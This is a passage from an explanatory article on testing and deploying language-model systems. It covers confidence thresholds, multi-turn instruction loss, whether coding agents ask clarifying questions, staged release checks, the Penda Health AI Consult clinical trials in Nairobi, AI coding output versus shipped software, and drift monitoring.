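| Qwen3-8B | 0.681 | 0.666 | 0.675 | 0.660 |

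Using both restoration and scaling gave the lowest penalty for all six models at both levels of error. Almost all of Gemma's improvement came from scaling. Qwen3-8B was better calibrated from the start and gained more from restoration.

### Choosing when to decline

Suppose a system that declines requests below a confidence threshold receives 100 of them, and would get 80 right if it answered them all. The numbers are invented:

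| Threshold | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 3 | 23 |

"Wrongly accepted" means that the system answered and was wrong, and "wrongly refused" means that it declined a request it would have answered correctly. The best threshold depends on how heavily each mistake is penalized. If the penalty is C for a wrong answer and R for a needless refusal, a well-calibrated system should answer when its confidence is above C / (C + R). When the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large, the threshold is 0.9, and the total penalties in the table are 180, 95 and 50. When the two penalties are equal, 0.6 is the best of the three thresholds.

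The rule works only if answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. On the original French questions, Gemma-3-27B was wrong 21.3% of the time, and its confidence was at least 0.8 in 78% of those cases, so a threshold of 0.8 would have caught only about a fifth of its errors. Qwen3-32B was wrong almost as often, but its confidence was that high in only 14% of those cases.

Scaling helps here by making the confidence threshold correspond roughly to the actual chance of being right. It cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence, and a single T may not suit every kind of input. When Qwen3-14B's confidence was between 0.4 and 0.5, it was right 51% of the time on the original questions and 34% of the time on the versions with heavier errors. This is only one confidence band for one model, but the overall calibration error did not reflect the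 difference.

A classifier's probabilities also add up to 1 even when none of its options fits, which helps explain why most systems in the HINT3 study gave so many out-of-scope messages high confidence scores. Developers need examples of such messages to set a chatbot's confidence threshold, and perhaps a separate category for them.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Asking a question can let the system answer a request it would otherwise decline. It also turns one message into a conversation, and models perform poorly when instructions arrive over several turns. Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

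In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, and supplies the numbers later. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and then has to correct that to five.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower in relative terms when the instruction was spread over several messages than when it was given all at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 90.2% to 64.3%. Putting all the pieces into a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so dividing the instruction into pieces had lost little information. In a smaller experiment with two models, spreading the instruction over just two messages was enough to lower performance.

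The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Their best runs were only 16% worse, while the difference between the best and worst runs of the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose full solutions too early and then rely on them too much.

They tried two ways of repeating what the user had said. These are the average scores on four tasks:

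| Model | All at once | In pieces | Each message repeats the earlier ones | A final message repeats everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

A final summary recovered about half of the loss, but in real use, the last message can't be identified in advance. Repeating everything each time is practical but recovered less.

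Another attempted fix was to reduce randomness. Lowering the temperature, the same divisor used in temperature scaling, makes a model choose its most probable words more often. When GPT-4o received complete instructions at once, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the difference between its good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. When the instructions came in pieces, the difference only fell from 41.0 to 31.8, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

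Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong, and to put everything in one message. The user can ask the model to collect what it has been told so far, then paste the result into the new conversation. The scores for single messages support this advice, but those messages contained the original pieces, and a model's own summary might leave something out.

The users were simulated, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) found a similar loss with newer coding agents. When a simulated developer revealed the requirements gradually and asked for revisions, the strongest models completed roughly half as many tasks. The agents seldom failed only because they hadn't obtained information, as they also forgot requirements and introduced bugs.

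### Whether coding agents ask

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, gave agents either the full description of a SWE-bench Verified problem or a vague summary of it. A simulated user had the full description and could answer questions. Without a prompt to ask, the agents almost never did. The researchers then compared a neutral prompt, which merely allowed questions, with a strong one, which called them critical to success:

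| Model | Neutral: did not ask when needed | Neutral: asked needlessly | Strong: did not ask when needed | Strong: asked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

The strong prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 more discriminating. It made Llama ask nearly every time, whether or not anything was missing.

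When the prompt required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama reached 54%. These figures are somewhat high because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and few real users would.

Newer agents did much worse on a harder test. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) altered 300 programming and database tasks so that each had three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent could not resolve alone. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

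| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The collapse results partly from the design. An agent that resolves each gap 61% of the time will resolve all four in a task only about 14% of the time, and the researchers kept only tasks that were nearly impossible to solve without resolving every gap. Ordinary requests can more often be completed with some gaps unresolved. The share of gaps resolved is the more useful result, and it was low for every model on programming tasks.

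Dividing the work between agents can help. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 61.2% of underspecified tasks as a single agent and 69.4% when a separate agent looked for missing information.

Asking good questions does not guarantee a working product. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), nine recent models questioned a simulated client and then built software from scratch, in 100 tasks based on real jobs worth at least $4,000 each. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, but its software passed every test on only 67 of the tasks, and the weakest model's did so on 39. A single failed test failed the whole task, so a few misunderstood requirements could account for part of the difference.

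### Asking questions or telling users what to supply

Questions take up the user's time. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiment, models asked an average of 2.6 to 6.0 questions per task. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four, and it also needed 75 steps to finish instead of 65. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find, while Qwen 3 Coder and Deepseek-v2 asked users for details that were already in the code.

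Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions are worth asking. Removing details from problem descriptions cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure were most strongly associated with success, followed by guidance on how to make the fix, though the margins of error overlapped. Users could more easily answer questions about what they had seen, such as the web address in an error message, than about the program's internal state.

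The researchers then trained a small separate model to ask useful questions that users could answer, and left the coding agent unchanged. The agent solved 36.8% of tasks with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked only 3.0 questions on average, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

A company could instead tell users what to put in the first message. For bug reports, it could ask them to paste the error message and say what should have happened, which was the detail that helped agents most in RealSWE. This takes one or two sentences and gives the agent everything at once, which avoids the loss that Laban and Hayashi found. But none of these experiments tested whether real users would follow the advice.

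Advice also cannot cover gaps that appear only once work has begun. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 read a database task but not explore the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps, down from 61%. Users would probably spend the least effort if they filled in a short form for the predictable details, then answered a few questions once the agent had explored its environment. The agent could then restart with the request and the answers combined in one instruction.

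People with symptoms are harder to advise than programmers because they often do not know which details matter. Many participants in the British medical trial left out relevant details.

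## Checking a remedy before and after release

A remedy can do well in its developer's tests and still fail in deployment. It may help only on the examples the developer worked on, break something that used to work, or produce good answers that users ignore. Developers can look for these problems in five steps, each closer to real use than the one before.

1. Score the old and new versions on real inputs that nobody has used for tuning. The developer sets these aside before starting work on the remedy. They expose a remedy that works only on familiar examples, such as training that protects a model against one kind of noise and no other.
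2. Rerun cases that the old version got right. If the new version fixes 60 cases in 1,000 and breaks 40, accuracy rises by two percentage points, but 40 requests that used to work now fail. The average in step 1 hides this. If none of 300 such cases breaks, the true share of breakages is probably below 1%.
3. Run the new version silently beside the old one, in what developers call shadow mode. It processes live messages, but users see only the old version's answers. This catches what stored cases miss, such as new topics and slow responses at busy times. An agent in shadow mode must not carry out its actions, or it might book a flight twice.
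4. Give the new version to a random share of users, starting with a small one. In shadow mode, people respond to the old version's answers, so the developer cannot see whether they would understand, trust or ignore the new ones.
5. After release, have experts review a random sample of outputs, including some that nobody complained about. This catches mistakes that users cannot see and problems that appear only later.

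Simulation is a poor substitute for releasing the system to real users. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) argues that AI has advanced fastest in fields such as programming and mathematics because developers can reproduce the work in a training environment. Most office work involves other people, whose behaviour is almost impossible to simulate. Lee gives no measurements, but user simulators match real customers poorly, which supports the argument.

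### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%, with each version handling its own group of cases. The number of cases per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions would appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 cases per group and 2,180 in total. Detecting a fall half as large, to 77.5%, would take about 4,200 per group.

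Scoring both versions on the same cases can need far fewer, because only the cases on which they disagree help to tell them apart. Suppose only the old version is right on 7.5% of cases and only the new one on 2.5%. The difference is again five points, but the versions disagree on just 10% of cases:

n = 7.84 × (0.10 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 306

If the two versions' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on 35% of cases and the developer would need 1,090 cases, still in one set instead of two. This kind of pairing works with stored inputs and in shadow mode, but not in a live release, where each user sees only one version.

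### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, carried out most of these steps with a tool called AI Consult. The tool is a remedy for clinicians' errors rather than a language system's, but the same checks apply. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The research team came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which funded the study and made GPT-4o, the model used in the tool.

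In the first version, from 2024, clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice. Penda reviewed 100 random cases, rated 85 of the answers good or outstanding and found none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The second version checks the patient's record automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge the red pop-up, but they still make every decision.

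From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode. The study covers nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The first month was a settling-in period, and the main results cover the seven weeks after it:

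| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, main period | Reduction in percentage points, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% | 8.8 |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 3.6 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 5.5 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 7.2 |

When the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors hardly changed, but the reduction in errors in choosing tests was no longer statistically significant.

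### What Penda changed during the rollout

Penda had tested the tool extensively beforehand and fixed several faults. One was that acknowledging a red alert set off another check, which could produce another red alert before the clinician had finished writing. Other problems appeared only in the clinics. Staff who watched clinicians at work found that answers often arrived too late to be useful, because many clinicians were using the tool at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also changed the model's instructions so that it stopped recommending tests its clinics could not perform.

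The most useful measure during the rollout was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of at least one section still raised a serious concern. At first this was 35 to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for the shadow group, who could not, so showing the alerts was having little effect. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group.

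Coaching probably helped, but the faster responses and better-tuned alerts came at around the same time, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The larger error reductions in the main period are weaker evidence because the margins of error for the two periods overlap and the reduction in test-choice errors shrank.

Some of the measured improvement may reflect better record-keeping. The physicians judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, with a median of 600 characters at the end of the study compared with 490. If a clinician asked a question but did not write it down, the physicians would have counted it as an omission. They also agreed only moderately on which visits contained errors.

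Language models found a larger benefit from AI Consult than physicians did. GPT-4.1, rating the same kind of notes, found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians found 12.7% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model, since AI Consult uses one too. Yet GPT-4.1's ratings matched individual physicians' ratings more closely than the physicians' ratings matched each other. A model's ratings can therefore agree well with experts' ratings and still overstate how well a remedy works.

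### Fewer errors without a clear benefit to patients

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

A larger study of patients' health followed in the same network. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or dying.

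Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool's effect probably lay between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Given these results, a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

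The clinicians' work improved with the tool. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high when clinicians used it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

The results differ partly because most errors in primary care have no visible consequences within two weeks. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the later trial. Clinicians also did not always follow the tool's advice. The reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial offered no incentives to use the tool.

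The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners aimed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They increased the number of patients by half because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The same allowance would raise 1,090 cases per group to about 1,640. Simulations suggested that detecting modest changes in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

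A benchmark had suggested a much larger advantage for AI. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan doctors on 507 written cases. Physicians who did not know the source of each answer rated the models higher in nine of 11 respects. For agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors averaged 2.86 out of 5 and the models 4.25 to 4.72. But none of the five was the model Penda used, and the doctors wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, where a brief answer could lose marks for omissions. The benchmark also compared models with doctors working alone, so it did not measure how much a model improves clinicians' work, which is what a clinic needs to know.

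### More code than finished software

Programming has the same problem, because writing code is only one stage in producing software. METR's trial timed individual tasks, but two studies from 2026 examined later stages.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

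He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI with coworkers in the same months, and estimated that AI use accounted for an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and the researchers could not determine how much of it was due to AI. Even the 1.5 estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, which makes it a favourable case.

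The number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%.

The company's target was the number of merged pull requests, which reflected none of this. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure is crude, because it misses undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain.

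*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more code changes. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (finished versions of a program).

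Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. If, to use invented numbers, writing code takes 40% of the work on a release and people do the other 60% at their old speed, even instant code could raise the number of releases by at most 67%, since 1/0.6 is 1.67. In most of the four app stores in the study, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them.

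This study was not randomised, and developers may adopt AI just as they begin a busy project. The researchers matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and found no such jump when developers adopted other coding tools, which makes this explanation less likely. The data cover little of the software that companies write for their own use, and a release can be large or trivial. Still, a company that counted only code changes would greatly overestimate its gains. It should also measure finished work and the workload of whoever handles the next stage.

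### A review of 28 cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue from 28 cases that the gap between benchmark results and usefulness is systematic across education, health care, software and law. They describe three kinds of failure. In "proxy displacement", a convenient score replaces the real goal. In "temporal collapse", a test measures what people can do with AI's help but not what they can do later without it. In "distributional concealment", a good average hides failures for particular groups.

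The cases cannot show how common these failures are. The main text does not explain how cases were found or chosen, and the appendix presents its cases as systems that did well on a benchmark and failed at what mattered, so there are no successes to compare them with. The number of cases also varies, from 28 in the summary to 25 and 24 elsewhere.

Several cases do not fit the paper's subject, which is generative AI in deployment. One is a hospital's sepsis predictor, which missed 67% of cases but is not generative AI. The case about AI-written summaries rests on memory experiments from 2006 and 2011, which predate such summaries. Another is that researchers seldom test whether students who use tutoring software can solve new kinds of problem, which is a lack of evidence rather than a failure. The paper's most detailed example, a coding assistant that weakens junior engineers' skills, is hypothetical.

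The three kinds of failure are still worth checking for after a release. The company that He and colleagues describe is an example of the first kind, since its count of merged changes rose while people reviewed less of the code. Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that monitoring detects harm only after it has happened, so it cannot replace tests before release.

### Drift, and how to notice it

A remedy that passes every check can later stop working because of drift, a change over time in what users send or in the system itself. Earlier test results then no longer apply.

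New users may write differently from the first ones, and existing users adapt. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% as clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, so the notes it checked in April differed from those it checked in January. Topics also change. A mattress shop's list of purposes chosen in 2019 would not have included deliveries during a lockdown.

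The model can also change, for instance when a supplier replaces it with a newer one. A confidence threshold, temperature setting or carefully worded instruction that worked well with the old model may not work well with the new one, even if the new one is better on average. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results are specific to one model version and one set of patients.

A developer can distinguish these causes by regularly scoring the system on a fixed set of old cases and on recent messages that people have just labelled. If only the score on recent messages falls, users or topics have probably changed. If the score on the old cases falls too, something in the system has changed.

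The samples have to be large enough to distinguish a real fall from chance. With 200 outputs a week and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone will move the weekly result between about 74% and 86%, so a single week at 75% is no cause for alarm. Over four weeks the range narrows to between 77% and 83%, so an average of 75% would be good evidence of a real fall.

The fixed set becomes less useful for judging new remedies as developers get to know it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this idea in a formula for how well a test item separates good systems from better ones:

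d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and φ is largest when θ = c. z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how familiar the item already is to developers or models, or how far they have tuned for it. An item with z = 0.5 is half as informative as an unknown one. The formula is an assumption, but it explains why a developer should keep replacing the protected inputs from step 1. The old inputs can move to the fixed set, where familiarity matters less because that set is used to detect breakages.

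Expert labels are expensive, so companies also track signals that cost almost nothing, such as how often users repeat a question. They first need to check these signals against expert judgement. At Penda, physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so the ratings were no guide to the quality of those choices.

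Users' behaviour can even be a misleading sign of quality. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that judged its care by whether patients returned would have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

To find out whether a remedy still helps, a company needs a current comparison. Penda could rule out a change in its patients as the reason for the fall in visits left in red, because the shadow group's rate had stayed the same. In the study by He and colleagues, only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last model release examined, too few to show whether the new model had made a difference. A company can keep a comparison group by leaving a small random share of users on the old version, where that is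 safe, or it can continue to run the old version in shadow mode.
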